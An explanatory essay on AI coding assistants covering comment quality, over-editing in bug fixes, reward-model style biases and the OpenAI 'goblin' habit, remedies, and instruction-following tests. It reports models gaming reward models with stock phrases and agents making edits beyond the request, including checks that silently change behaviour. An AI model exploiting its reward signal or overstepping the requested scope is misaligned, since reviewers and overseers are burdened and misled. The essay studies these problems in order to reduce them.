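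Authors who admit to AI help may lose the board's trust. Pantelides reports that unacknowledged use is already widespread, and a rule that only demands disclosure gives authors another reason to keep quiet. Results from Meyers and colleagues suggest that permitting AI use won't be enough to change that. A board that wants honest answers should tell authors which uses it welcomes, such as checking a draft for missing risks, before asking what they used.

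## Writing code comments and keeping edits to what was asked

Before a code change joins a project, a colleague usually reviews it as a *diff*, a list of the lines it removes and adds. An assistant's unrequested edits are easy to see in a diff, but they still take up the reviewer's time, because she can't tell which of forty changed lines matter until she has read all forty.

A comment is a note in the code for human readers, and the computer ignores it when running the program. A false comment therefore causes no error, and tests won't catch it.

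### What comments are for

Programmers mostly agree that a comment should explain why the code does something, because the code already shows what it does. That explanation belongs in the file. Google tells its reviewers that explanations left only in the review tool don't help people who read the code later.

Python programmers also attach descriptions called *docstrings* to functions. Real Python, a tutorial site, recommends docstrings for explaining how to use a function and comments for local decisions that aren't obvious from the code.

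A new comment should match the ones around it. *PEP 8*, the Python style guide (van Rossum, Warsaw and Coghlan, 2001), ranks consistency within a function or module first, then consistency within the project, then consistency with the guide itself. If the other comments in a file are short fragments, an assistant should write a short fragment too.

A wrong comment is worse than no comment. *To Comment or Not To Comment* gives the example of "Add item to cart" written above a line that removes the item. It also warns against quotas, such as one comment per ten lines, because they produce unnecessary comments.

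### Three comments on the 30-day constant

Princeton's *Composing Clear Code* advises beginners to replace bare numbers with named constants. A name like `PAYMENT_TERM_DAYS` already does much of a comment's work. An assistant might still add any of these:

```python
PAYMENT_TERM_DAYS = 30  # Set the payment term to 30 days
PAYMENT_TERM_DAYS = 30  # A month of suspense for the accounts team
PAYMENT_TERM_DAYS = 30  # Clause 7 of standard contract; runs from invoice date
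```

The first comment only repeats the code. If the company shortens its terms to 14 days, a programmer may change the number and forget the comment. The next reader will see 14 in the code and 30 in the comment, and will have to find out which is right.

The second is a joke that programmers will see every time they open the file. It also equates 30 days with a month, which is wrong for most months.

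The third is useful because it gives the start date and the source of the number, so anyone who wants to change the constant knows to check the contract first.

But the assistant can write the third comment only if it has seen the contract. If it has seen only the code, it would have to invent the clause number, and a false reason is more likely to mislead a reader than a bad joke is. An assistant that doesn't know the reason should leave the comment out or, if the reason matters, ask for it.

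### Who bears the cost of a bad comment

The reviewer reads the comment first, and a poor comment can make her judgement worse. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers AI-written assertions, which are lines that stop a program if a stated condition is false. The programmers had to decide whether each condition was right for the function beside it. They judged 74 percent of the right assertions correctly but only 49 percent of the wrong ones, about as good as guessing.

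Some of the assertions came with an explanatory comment, and overall the comments didn't help. Poor comments led to less accurate judgements than good ones. They also made people more confident than no comment did (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5).

Later maintainers have the same problem and can't ask the author. Increasingly, another AI model also reads the comment and may take it as fact. *CodeCrash* (2025) added false comments to code and asked models to predict the code's output. In one case, GPT-4o worked through the code correctly, then accepted a false comment that a crucial line had no effect.

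That is a single case with an old model, but other work suggests the same. The survey *Large Language Models (LLMs) for Source Code Analysis* (2025) cites a study in which incorrect documentation significantly hindered models' understanding of code, while missing documentation had little effect. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026) tested comments generated from buggy code. Models did no better with them, and sometimes slightly worse, because the comments described the faulty behaviour as if it were intended.

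### Latitude within one repository

A *repository* stores a project's files and their history. It often contains code with very different stakes, so one rule for all code is too crude. The examples in this table are invented.

| Code | What a bad comment or stray edit can do | Latitude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Throwaway script that renames photos | Briefly confuse the one person who uses it | Plenty, including a joke if the user likes them |
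| Library that several teams share | Mislead programmers who never saw the request | Little: follow the existing style and comment only on reasons |
| Public interface that customers' programs call | Break those programs if a function's name or behaviour changes | None in names or behaviour; plain, exact docstrings |
| Controller for a lift's doors | Injure someone | None: every changed line must serve the request |

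*How to do a good code review* makes a similar distinction about how much review a project needs, contrasting a single-player game with a web server, where security and reliability are crucial. People can also keep using a script beyond its original purpose. If a colleague starts running the photo script every night on customers' files, the missing explanation of what it deletes could cause harm, though the joke would still be harmless.

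### How AI-written comments differ

AI-written code seems to contain more comments than human code, though the largest study has a weakness. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) matched 7,471 AI-written files with human-written files from the same projects. The two groups differed little in structure and had almost the same share of blank lines, but the AI files had a higher share of comments.

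The researchers found the AI code by searching for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT", so every AI file contained at least one comment, which raises the average. Developers who label AI code may also comment a lot.

In *Echoes of AI* (2025), a controlled experiment, 79 percent of developers with an AI assistant added comments in one programming task, compared with 54 percent of those without. The researchers warn that AI comments are often superficial and offer little to people, though they may help a model that edits the code later. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 481 developers in which a leading reason for rejecting AI comments was that they sounded unnatural and had the wrong tone.

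Models differ greatly in how much they comment their code. *Talking to Itself While Coding* (2026) measured what share of generated code was comments, first with no instruction about them and then with an instruction to write none. These are some of the smaller or older models in the study.

| Model | No instruction | Told to write none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 39.5% | 0.1% |
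| GPT-5.4 Nano | 39.4% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 37.7% | 26.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 22.6% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 0.6% | 0.1% |

A rule against comments would greatly change Gemini's output and barely change Codex Mini's, while Qwen3 would still comment heavily. *MultiAIGCD* (2025) likewise found comments in some code from models that had been told to omit them. An operator should therefore measure how much its model comments before writing a rule about comments.

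### A one-line fix with forty changed lines

Suppose the invoicing program decides whether a payment is late like this:

```python
def is_overdue(invoice_date, today):
    return today >= invoice_date + timedelta(days=PAYMENT_TERM_DAYS)
```

An invoice dated 1 March is due on 31 March, so a customer who pays that day is on time. But the program checks the due date with `>=`, which means "on or after", so it sends a reminder on 31 March. Changing `>=` to `>` fixes this. An assistant asked to make that fix changes 40 lines.

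| Changed lines | Purpose |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Change `>=` to `>` |
| 14 | Check the dates, and return "not overdue" if one is missing |
| 12 | Add a docstring and comments |
| 8 | Reorder imports and change quotation marks |
| 5 | Rename variables |

The 14 lines of checks do the most harm, although they look responsible. The old program stopped with an error when an invoice had no date, so somebody noticed. The new one treats that invoice as never overdue, and the company never asks for the money.

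A simple measure of the excess is

excess ratio = changed lines / needed lines

Here the ratio is 40/1 = 40. A perfect fix scores 1. The inverse, 1/40 or 2.5 percent, is the share of the edit that was necessary.

In real work the reviewer has to estimate the number of needed lines. She can undo parts of the change and rerun the tests, since a part she can undo without making a test fail probably wasn't needed for the fix. The estimate is only as good as the tests. The ratio also doesn't measure harm, because eight reordered imports raise it more than one renamed public function.

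Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, use a finer measure. They split the code into *tokens*, such as names and operators, and count the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one version into the other. They divide that count by the length of the longer version to get a distance *d*. The excess is then

*E* = *d*(model's version, faulty version) − *d*(minimal fix, faulty version)

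For example, if the minimal fix changes one token in a 50-token function, its distance is 1/50 = 0.02. If the model's version has 100 tokens and takes 60 edits to reach, its distance is 60/100 = 0.60, and the excess is 0.58.

Three experienced developers compared pairs of fixes for the study. When a majority agreed on which fix was easier to review, their choice matched the measure 94.8 percent of the time. But the measure excludes comments and layout, so an unrequested joke in a comment can raise the line count without affecting the measure.

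### How often models edit too much

Zhu and colleagues put one or two small bugs into each of 400 short Python functions, so they knew the minimal fix in advance. One function needed only a single changed line to pass all five tests, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60. Among models that passed the tests on every attempt at this function, the median number of added lines ranged from 2 to 60.

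The researchers then had an AI model sort 530 working fixes with a very large excess into groups, which could overlap. Of these fixes, 64 percent added broad checks or fallbacks, like the missing-date check, 63 percent solved the task again by a different route, and 35 percent changed what the function returned or affected. A person audited 100 of these large edits. Among the clear cases, about 82 percent were unnecessary and the rest were valid alternative fixes.

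*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) also found that passing tests is a poor measure of restraint. It told nine models to make minimal edits and measured the share of edited lines that a fix needed, allowing a small margin. These are the two most precise and two least precise models.

| Model | Edited lines that the fix needed | Programs that passed the tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.8% | 75.7% |
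| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.4% | 78.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 45.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 39.7% | 76.1% |

DeepSeek would rank first if only test results counted, but more than half of its edited lines earned no credit. The researchers had removed the examples that most models handled perfectly, so models would probably score better on everyday bugs.

Both of those studies used planted bugs, but Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, compared AI models' fixes for real problems in open-source projects with human programmers' fixes. For every model, more than 15 percent of successful fixes were over one and a half times as long as the human one, and newer models tended to write longer fixes. AI judges attributed the extra length to changes beyond the request in 50 to 65 percent of the longer fixes, and to excessive documentation in 20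 to 30 percent. The researchers had told the judges to treat the human fix as ideal, so a useful extra check would have counted as excess.

AI code that people have chosen to keep looks more restrained. Mao and colleagues found that commits (saved sets of changes) were smaller when they included AI code. But developers returned to the AI code more often over the following 30 and 90 days.

### The work this creates for reviewers

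A *coding agent* is an assistant that edits files and runs commands by itself. It often submits its work as a *pull request*, a proposed change that takes effect only if somebody accepts it. Agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month on GitHub in June 2026, according to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026). Some projects have stopped accepting work from strangers. Ghostty, a terminal program, automatically closes pull requests from people no maintainer has vouched for, and the web browser Ladybird takes code only from its own maintainers.

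*VeeReview* (2026) cites a 46 percent rejection rate for fixes proposed by agents. That figure doesn't measure over-editing, because reviewers rejected fixes for reasons ranging from technical faults to the fix no longer being relevant.

When people intervene in agents' work, they often address house style. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes a study in which they mostly gave guidance, such as enforcing a project's conventions or explaining its context. But people intervened in a smaller share of agents' pull requests than of human ones, and the typical request received no comments on specific lines, so reviewers can't be relied on to catch every stray edit.

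### Rules in prompts and repositories

Willison, a programmer who collects system prompts, reports that OpenAI and Mistral publish the prompts for their coding agents, Codex CLI and Vibe. In its 2025 prompt for Codex CLI, OpenAI told the model to keep changes minimal, mention unrelated bugs without fixing them, and leave out inline comments unless the user requested them.

The later prompt for GPT-5.5, quoted in Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*, instructs the model to give the "highest-signal context" instead of an exhaustive description and to use a tone that matches its personality. It also bans platitudes and irrelevant mentions of creatures. These instructions mostly concern the model's messages to the user, where a little personality does less harm than in a file.

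An agent's pull-request description falls between code and chat, because strangers read it but no program runs it. In *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026), Claude Code's descriptions were long and used emoji, while GitHub Copilot's often included code blocks. An operator that cares about emoji should therefore name pull requests in its rule, as well as code and chat.

Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of a rule about scope, though not within a full product prompt, by adding "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the request to fix a function. Average excess editing fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and the share of working fixes rose by 2.3 percentage points. For GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort, excess editing fell from 0.299 to 0.159, which is still a lot. The clause is easy to add, so it is worth including when a user wants a small fix.

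Training can reduce unnecessary edits further. A small Qwen model rewarded only for passing tests scored 0.189 for excess editing on unfamiliar kinds of bug. Adding a penalty for unnecessary edits lowered the score to 0.050, and the model fixed slightly more bugs. Models may over-edit partly because their training rewarded working code regardless of the size of the change.

Projects can also set their own rules in a file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which an agent reads before it starts. More than 60,000 public repositories have one, according to *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026). The study found that agents followed the instructions well but weren't significantly better at completing tasks. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) mentions another study that found no significant effect on correctness. The files could still be useful for style, since code can pass every test and still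 break the project's conventions.

Long instruction files may work less well. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (2026) examined files averaging 111 instructions, and AI judges found that agents satisfied only about 42 percent of them. An agent that pruned the files without knowing the reasons for the rules cut them to 105 instructions, and compliance fell to 38 percent. With notes explaining the reasons, it cut them to 92, and compliance rose to 44 percent. The test covered only 11 repositories, but it suggests that instructions, like code, are easier to maintain when someone has written down why they exist.

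### When more comments help

The case for more comments is strongest when the reader doesn't know the language or the code. *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (2025) reviews earlier experiments in which comments helped programmers understand code. In one, comments on individual Java methods helped but comments on whole classes didn't. Another experiment suggests that comments make code seem more readable whatever their quality, so a learner's approval is weak evidence that a comment taught her anything.

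Wang and colleagues note that experienced developers prefer to inspect the code, while novices may rely more on plain-language explanations. So the readers who most need comments are probably the least able to spot a wrong one. For a student, "`>` means the due date itself still counts as on time" is a good comment, though it would waste an expert's time.

Comments can also help a model that works on the code later. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* found that comments can improve a model's bug-fixing, provided they are complete and correct.

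Learners often work on code that other people will maintain. A trainee fixing `is_overdue` at work may need a paragraph on how Python compares dates, but her colleagues don't. The assistant can explain the comparison in the chat, where she can ask questions, and change one character in the file.

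## How training produces flourishes, and how to remove them

A programmer who tells an assistant to leave jokes out of its comments is working against habits the model learned in training. Forbidding a habit stops some of them immediately but not others. The remedies also act at different points, so it helps to know how a habit forms.

### How a slight preference becomes a habit

A flourish can start with a preference too small for any rater to notice. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had two versions of a small Llama model continue 9,853 medical abstracts. The base version used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words. The version with preference training and other instruction training used it 51 times per million. They then showed people pairs of abstracts on the same subject and of similar length, one of which had many more of the words that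 the second version overused. People chose the abstract with more of those words 52.4 percent of the time.

A reward model turns choices like these into scores. The standard formula, called the Bradley–Terry model, gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B. If *d* is A's score minus B's score, then

*P*(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−*d*))

If the scores are equal, *d* is zero and the probability is one half. Inverting the formula gives the score difference for a known preference rate. For a 52.4 percent preference, it is ln(0.524/0.476), or about 0.10.

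The preference for lists is stronger. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from a dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one answer in a pair had a list or similar structure, annotators chose it 65.5 percent of the time. Some of those answers probably also had better content. But if a reward model learns to attribute this whole preference to the list, it will give lists a bonus of about 0.64.

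Suppose a customer asks when an invoice dated 1 March is due. The content scores here are invented.

| Answer | Content | Bonus for the list | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One plain sentence: "It's due on 31 March." | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Three bullets, one of which says "due in about a month" | 1.6 | 0.64 | 2.24 |

Without the bonus, the plain answer leads by 0.4 and has a 60 percent chance of being preferred. With the bonus, it trails by 0.24 and its chance drops to 44 percent. An assistant trained on these scores will learn to write the bullets and the vaguer date.

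Training can also exaggerate a tiny bonus for a word. If two answers are equally good but one scores 0.1 higher for saying "nuanced", raters will choose that answer about 52 times in 100, but a training method that keeps the highest-scoring answer will keep it every time.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, showed that a small amount of biased data can bias a reward model towards lists. They first trained a reward model on data with no lists. When two answers were identical except that one used a list, the model scored the list version higher 51 percent of the time. This rose to 77.5 percent after they added pairs that favoured lists, which made up 0.7 percent of the data. Assistants trained with biased reward models used more lists and bold text. The effect was strongest when the assistant kept writing new answers for the reward model to score, since adding bold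 text raises a score more easily than improving the content.

### How much reward models overvalue style

To separate style from substance, Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers to be longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, and kept everything else as similar as they could. In one example, "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure" becomes a sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis". Three people and four reward models judged each pair.

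The reward models' choices differed from the human majority's 39.4 percent of the time on average, and more than half the time on jargon and vagueness. People liked answers slightly less when they had more of these features (an average correlation of −0.12), whereas the reward models scored such answers higher (+0.36).

Lists were the exception, because people usually agreed with the reward models, which scored the more structured version higher 89.5 percent of the time. The prompts were one-sentence chat questions, so this agreement is not evidence that readers want bullets in a contract.

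*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) reports the same problem in a reward model trained on the same collection. The model was tested on RM-Bench, which supplies right and wrong answers in three styles, from short and plain to long and formatted. It chose the right answer 87.6 percent of the time when that answer had the more elaborate style, but only 42.4 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing, when the wrong answer did.

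An assistant trained against such a model can develop odd habits. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), an assistant for clinical counselling went from almost never opening with "Okay" to doing so in about 60 percent of replies by the end of training. Another, trained on creative writing, put the word "galactic" in almost all its stories, whatever the prompt.

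Training can reward flourishes without anyone intending it. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used pairs of AI judges with different hidden preferences, such as for elephants or tigers, to score a model's answers during training. In the two cases where the researchers isolated the part of the score on which the judges differed, it made up only a few percent of the variation but was enough to pass on the preference. When they removed that part, the model no longer picked up the preference. A lab that inspected only the large components of its reward would have missed the part responsible.

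### The goblins

The best-documented case of a flourish spreading through a product is the use of "goblin" by OpenAI's models, which the company described in its own account. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI investigated the model's verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. The words appeared in metaphors, and the increases didn't seem alarming at the time.

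The increase was bigger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. The optional "Nerdy" personality, whose prompt asked for playful language, produced 2.5 percent of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin". The average Nerdy response therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the average response without that personality.

The prompt didn't mention goblins, so OpenAI looked at the training. It used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers to the same task with and without the creature words. OpenAI had unknowingly rewarded those words while trying to encourage the playful Nerdy style. The reward for that style gave higher scores to the answers with creature words in 76.2 percent of the audited datasets.

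That explained the Nerdy responses but not the goblins elsewhere, since the reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. OpenAI tracked the words during training with and without the prompt, and found that they increased by nearly the same relative proportion in both cases. For example, if mentions tripled from 1 in 100 to 3 in 100 with the prompt, they would roughly triple from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000 without it. The habit could therefore spread everywhere while most goblins still came from Nerdy responses.

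OpenAI thinks a feedback loop then reinforced the habit:

1. The reward favours playful answers, and some of those contain goblins.
2. The model mentions goblins more often in the answers it writes during training.
3. The lab reuses some of those answers as examples for *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate the answers it is given.
4. The model gets into the habit more firmly, and can supply more such examples.

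If the lab stores those examples without the Nerdy prompt, the next model cannot learn that the goblins came from one personality. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did.

The account describes no experiment in which OpenAI retrained a model without the reward to see whether the goblins still appeared. But the comparison of answers to the same task and the parallel rise with and without the prompt make the explanation convincing.

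OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so for that model the company also added a ban on mentioning creatures to Codex's instructions. PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI* quotes the ban, which covers six named creatures and all other animals "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

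### Six remedies

OpenAI used several remedies at once because each reaches a different part of the problem.

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it risks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban in the system prompt | One product, almost immediately | The habit stays in the model, and naming a word can make it more likely |
| Removing the reward | The source of the habit | Losing the style the reward was for |
| Filtering the data | Copies of the habit in later training | Deleting good examples |
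| Debiasing the reward model | A general bonus for length, lists or jargon | Overcorrecting, so that useful lists lose too |
| Training on contrasting contexts | Flourishes in the wrong kind of text | Teaching a superficial cue, such as the word "contract" |
| Editing pass before delivery | Flourishes that got past everything else | Changing the meaning |

### Bans in the system prompt

How well a ban works depends on the model. *The Last Fingerprint* measured this with em dashes per 1,000 words of essay.

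| Instruction | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.75 | 8.46 | 8.66 | 11.51 |
| Avoid Markdown formatting | 0.15 | 0.19 | 4.75 | 8.20 |
| Avoid Markdown formatting and em dashes | 0 | 0 | 1.57 | 3.86 |

Even with the ban, GPT-4.1 used more em dashes than the average of 3.23 in eight published essays by people. GPT-5.4 used hardly any to begin with, presumably because OpenAI had changed its training.

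A ban is weakest against the words a model is most likely to use. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) gave Qwen2.5 7B questions with one obvious answer and forbade that answer, such as asking for the capital of France without the word "Paris". The forbidden word appeared in 5 percent of samples when the model would otherwise have given it less than 20 percent of the time, and in 44 percent when the model would have given it at least 80 percent of the time. In most failures the ban was too weak to keep the word out, but in 27 percent the instruction raised the word's probability.

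The model is small and old, and the test is unusually hard because "Paris" has no good substitute, while a goblin metaphor nearly always does. Researchers also disagree about how often naming something backfires. Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, found a rebound right after an instruction not to mention something that grew when more text or related text followed. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) did not consistently find an effect this strong. It found that a forbidden idea was still detectable in the model's activations, but less so than one the prompt had simply mentioned.

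Describing the desired style, as in "describe bugs literally", is safer than listing creatures to avoid, and it takes little effort. If a ban has to name something, it needs an exception like the one in Codex, or a programmer writing a fantasy game will struggle to get help with the game's goblins.

Adding a style description to a prompt can make models less likely to follow its other rules. *PersonaFactory* (2026) tested this on 200 conversations whose system prompts set a checkable rule, such as a limit of 80 words or no Markdown. Models followed the rule 86 percent of the time, but only 58 percent of the time when a style description was added below it. Moving the rule to the end as an explicit override raised this only to 66 percent. An operator that adds "be witty" to a prompt should therefore check that models still follow the other rules.

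### Removing the reward and filtering the data

Removing the reward deals with the cause, but only for models that haven't been trained yet. OpenAI's account doesn't report how often a model trained after the fixes mentions goblins, so it doesn't show how well the fixes worked.

A crude filter can remove good examples along with bad ones. OpenAI noticed that most uses of "frog" in its data were legitimate, so deleting every example with the word would have removed good answers. Zhang and colleagues used a crude filter on lists and bold text, which deleted 57 percent of their pairs. The new reward model was almost neutral about both formats, but its accuracy fell from 98.3 to 92.2 percent on a chat test and from 85.1 to 81.4 percent on a reasoning test.

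They did better by keeping the data and training the reward model to score quality and formatting separately. Ignoring the formatting score cut the model's preference for lists from 92.5 to 54 percent without reducing its accuracy on those tests.

Labs can also add penalties for new habits as they appear during training, as *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* does. The most common habits persisted at low rates until training ended, so their penalties had to stay in place.

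### Debiasing the reward model

Bharadwaj and colleagues corrected their reward models by training them on *counterfactual examples*. They took pairs of answers in which neither had a given fault, such as jargon, rewrote the rejected answer to add it, and trained the reward model to keep preferring the original winner. After training on many pairs in which the jargon-filled answer loses, the reward model should stop treating jargon as a sign of quality.

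The repair cut the reward models' average disagreement with people from 39.4 to 32.5 percent and hardly changed their general accuracy. Nearly all the improvement came from vagueness, where disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points, and jargon, where it fell by 17.1. Disagreement on length fell by only 3.4 points. It rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent on structure and from 40.6 to 44.4 percent on flattery. The models' preference for lists had already been about as strong as people's, so the repair made it too weak.

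Wang, Donoway and Murfet changed how much each training pair counted without changing the pairs themselves. The reward model's accuracy rose by 14.2 points when style favoured the wrong answer, but fell by 14.0 points when style favoured the right one. When both answers had the same style, it barely moved, from 70.6 to 69.1 percent. The model relied less on style but hadn't become a better judge of content. Its accuracy was still 17 points higher when style favoured the right answer than when it favoured the wrong one, down from 45 points before.

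Reward models can sometimes be debiased without retraining. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) found the internal features of a reward model that respond to Markdown and switched off ten of them while it scored answers. Across six reward models, accuracy on questions where style favoured the wrong answer rose by an average of 7.3 points. *RewardExplainer* (2026) automates the search for biases, which could help with unexpected habits such as the goblins, and then trains on counterfactual examples like those of Bharadwaj and colleagues.

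A more accurate reward model should produce an assistant with fewer stylistic habits, but Bharadwaj and colleagues tested only the repaired reward models and didn't train an assistant with them.

### An editing pass before delivery

An operator that can't retrain the model can have a second model, or the same one again, edit flourishes out of each draft. An editor has an advantage over a ban because it can judge each phrase in the context of the finished text. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a tic as a recurring expression "only weakly tied to local communicative need". By that definition, the tenth "invoice" in a contract isn't a tic, though a program that counts repeated words would flag it.

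A model used as an editor has habits too, and they can change a text's meaning. Models told to fix only the grammar of student essays changed what the students had argued. A model told to remove ornament could just as easily remove a "might" and make a claim sound more certain than the writer intended.

A safer design protects certain words and rejects any edit that loses them. *PersonaFactory* runs a check like this when it restyles finished replies. On 35 percent of turns, the restyled version had lost something protected, so the program kept the original. This high failure rate suggests that an editor without the check would let many such losses through. The protected words should include every number, defined term and "shall" in a payment clause, and every word that expresses likelihood in a board paper.

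I found no measurement of how many flourishes such a pass removes from real contracts or board papers, or how often it damages them.

### Suppressing a habit or tying it to context

Suppression alone can now work very well. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) identified thousands of phrases that Google's Gemma 3 12B overused in fiction, including the name Elara, which it used about 85,000 times as often as people do. They trained the model to prefer several alternatives at each point where one of these phrases began, and to leave its other word choices alone. This removed about 90 percent of the phrases and kept writing quality within 1 percent of the original. A standard form of preference training on the same examples removed 80 to 82 percent and lowered quality by 6 to 15 points out of 100.

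But an assistant that never uses a flourish anywhere would write a poor wedding toast. Suppose a reward model scores an answer as

*r* = *q* + *w* × *s*

where *q* is the quality of the content, *s* is the amount of flourish and *w* is the bonus for each unit of it. Debiasing moves *w* towards zero for every request. That suits an answer about a due date. In a toast *w* should be positive, and in a contract it should be strongly negative. No single value of *w* is right for all three, so it has to depend on the request.

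Paech and colleagues also built a filter that makes listed words less likely while the model writes, without forbidding them, so "tapestry" still appears in an essay about tapestries. But the filter lets a word through because the model gives it a high probability, which can come from a strong habit as well as from the topic.

A more direct method is to train the reward model on the same pair of answers in contrasting contexts. For the request "tell the customer that payment is due in 30 days", a lab could take a plain answer and a joking one, then prefer the joking answer when the text is a chat message to an old friend and the plain one when it is a contract clause. A fixed bonus for either style can't fit both preferences, so the reward model has to use the context.

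The training pairs need to include casual texts with high stakes, such as the babysitter's message, and formal texts with low stakes, such as the grand wedding toast. Otherwise the model will learn that formal text should be plain and casual text can be playful, whatever the stakes.

*PairPref* (2026) builds test items in much this way. Each item keeps the request and the user's stored preference the same and changes only the situation, so the preference should guide the answer in one case but not the other. *PairPref* is a test of assistants, but a lab could build training pairs the same way.

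Two other lines of research try to confine a trained habit to the context where it was taught. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) trains a goblin habit under one system prompt and measures it under others. It then tests whether penalising any change in the model's behaviour under a reference prompt keeps the habit from spreading.

The other method is *inoculation prompting*, which adds an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted trait, and removes the instruction afterwards. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers in all-caps Spanish, under the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." Without the instruction, the model answered in English, often still in capitals. It had learned to associate Spanish with the instruction rather than with answering in general. Another 2025 paper with the same main title applied the method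 to playful, brief answers, and the model kept nearly all the playfulness but almost none of the brevity.

These results seem to conflict with the goblin case, where OpenAI also trained a style under a prompt that asked for it, but the habit spread beyond that prompt. One possible reason is that the Nerdy prompt asked for playfulness, not for creatures. Tan and colleagues found that the instruction has to describe the trait, and that a similar instruction without that description didn't work. They also used supervised fine-tuning, whereas the goblins came from reinforcement learning and then got into data that OpenAI reused.

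No one seems to have published an experiment that trains an assistant on the same request at low and high stakes and then counts the flourishes in each. Until then, an operator can get some of the benefit of such training by splitting the work between two model calls. The first, with no personality in its prompt, drafts the high-stakes clause. The second, with the personality, writes the rest of the reply, and ordinary code inserts the clause unchanged.

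## Testing whether style fits the stakes

An operator that has banned metaphors from contract clauses, or split the drafting between two model calls, needs to know whether the change worked. Published tests don't help much, because most check whether a model followed an instruction. When a model puts a metaphor in a contract, it usually does so without being asked, so these tests rarely detect it.

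### Tests of instructions that somebody gave

The best-known test of this kind is IFEval, from 2023. According to *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025), its 541 prompts use 25 types of instruction that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required keyword. IFEval is now too easy, since models with as few as 2 billion parameters score above 80 percent, as Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues note in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025). They think most models have learned those 25 types without learning to follow precise instructions in general.

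IFBench, a test of instruction following, has 300 prompts and 58 new types of instruction, one of which requires the model to write two statements for every question it writes. In 2025 GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50 percent. xAI's Grok 4.3 now has the top score, 83.3 percent, according to *IFBench Benchmark* by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. In June the firm dropped IFBench from its overall index because the test no longer separated the leading models (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

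A high score on Pyatkin and colleagues' test is weak evidence of stylistic restraint, because they kept only instructions that a program can easily check, such as "use at most 40 words", which leaves out instructions like "don't sound pompous". A payment clause containing a ticking-clock metaphor could still meet the word limit.

IFBench wasn't designed to measure flourishes, but its strict and loose scores can help detect them. For the loose score, the program removes the first or last line of the answer and some formatting before it checks. Assistants tend to put phrases like "Great question!" or "Let me know if you'd like any changes" in those lines. If a model's loose score is much higher than its strict score, unrequested extras have probably been making its answers fail the strict check. An operator could measure the same gap on its own prompts.

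Training a model for these tests can make its other answers worse. When Pyatkin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on checkable instructions, its IFBench score rose from 25.5 to 44.6, but its score on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares chat answers, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. The researchers give the example of a user who wants a tiramisu recipe in which no word appears twice. Many models would prioritize the recipe, but models trained this way tend to prioritize the rule.

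Vaguer instructions about style need a grader that can judge the text. InfoBench (2024) splits 500 instructions into 2,250 smaller questions. FollowBench (2024; described briefly in *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, 2026) includes style as one of its five kinds of constraint, makes its instructions harder in steps, and uses language models as graders. For a formal payment reminder, a grader might check separately that the letter is formal and that it states the amount. A pun would not lower the score unless one of the questions covered it.

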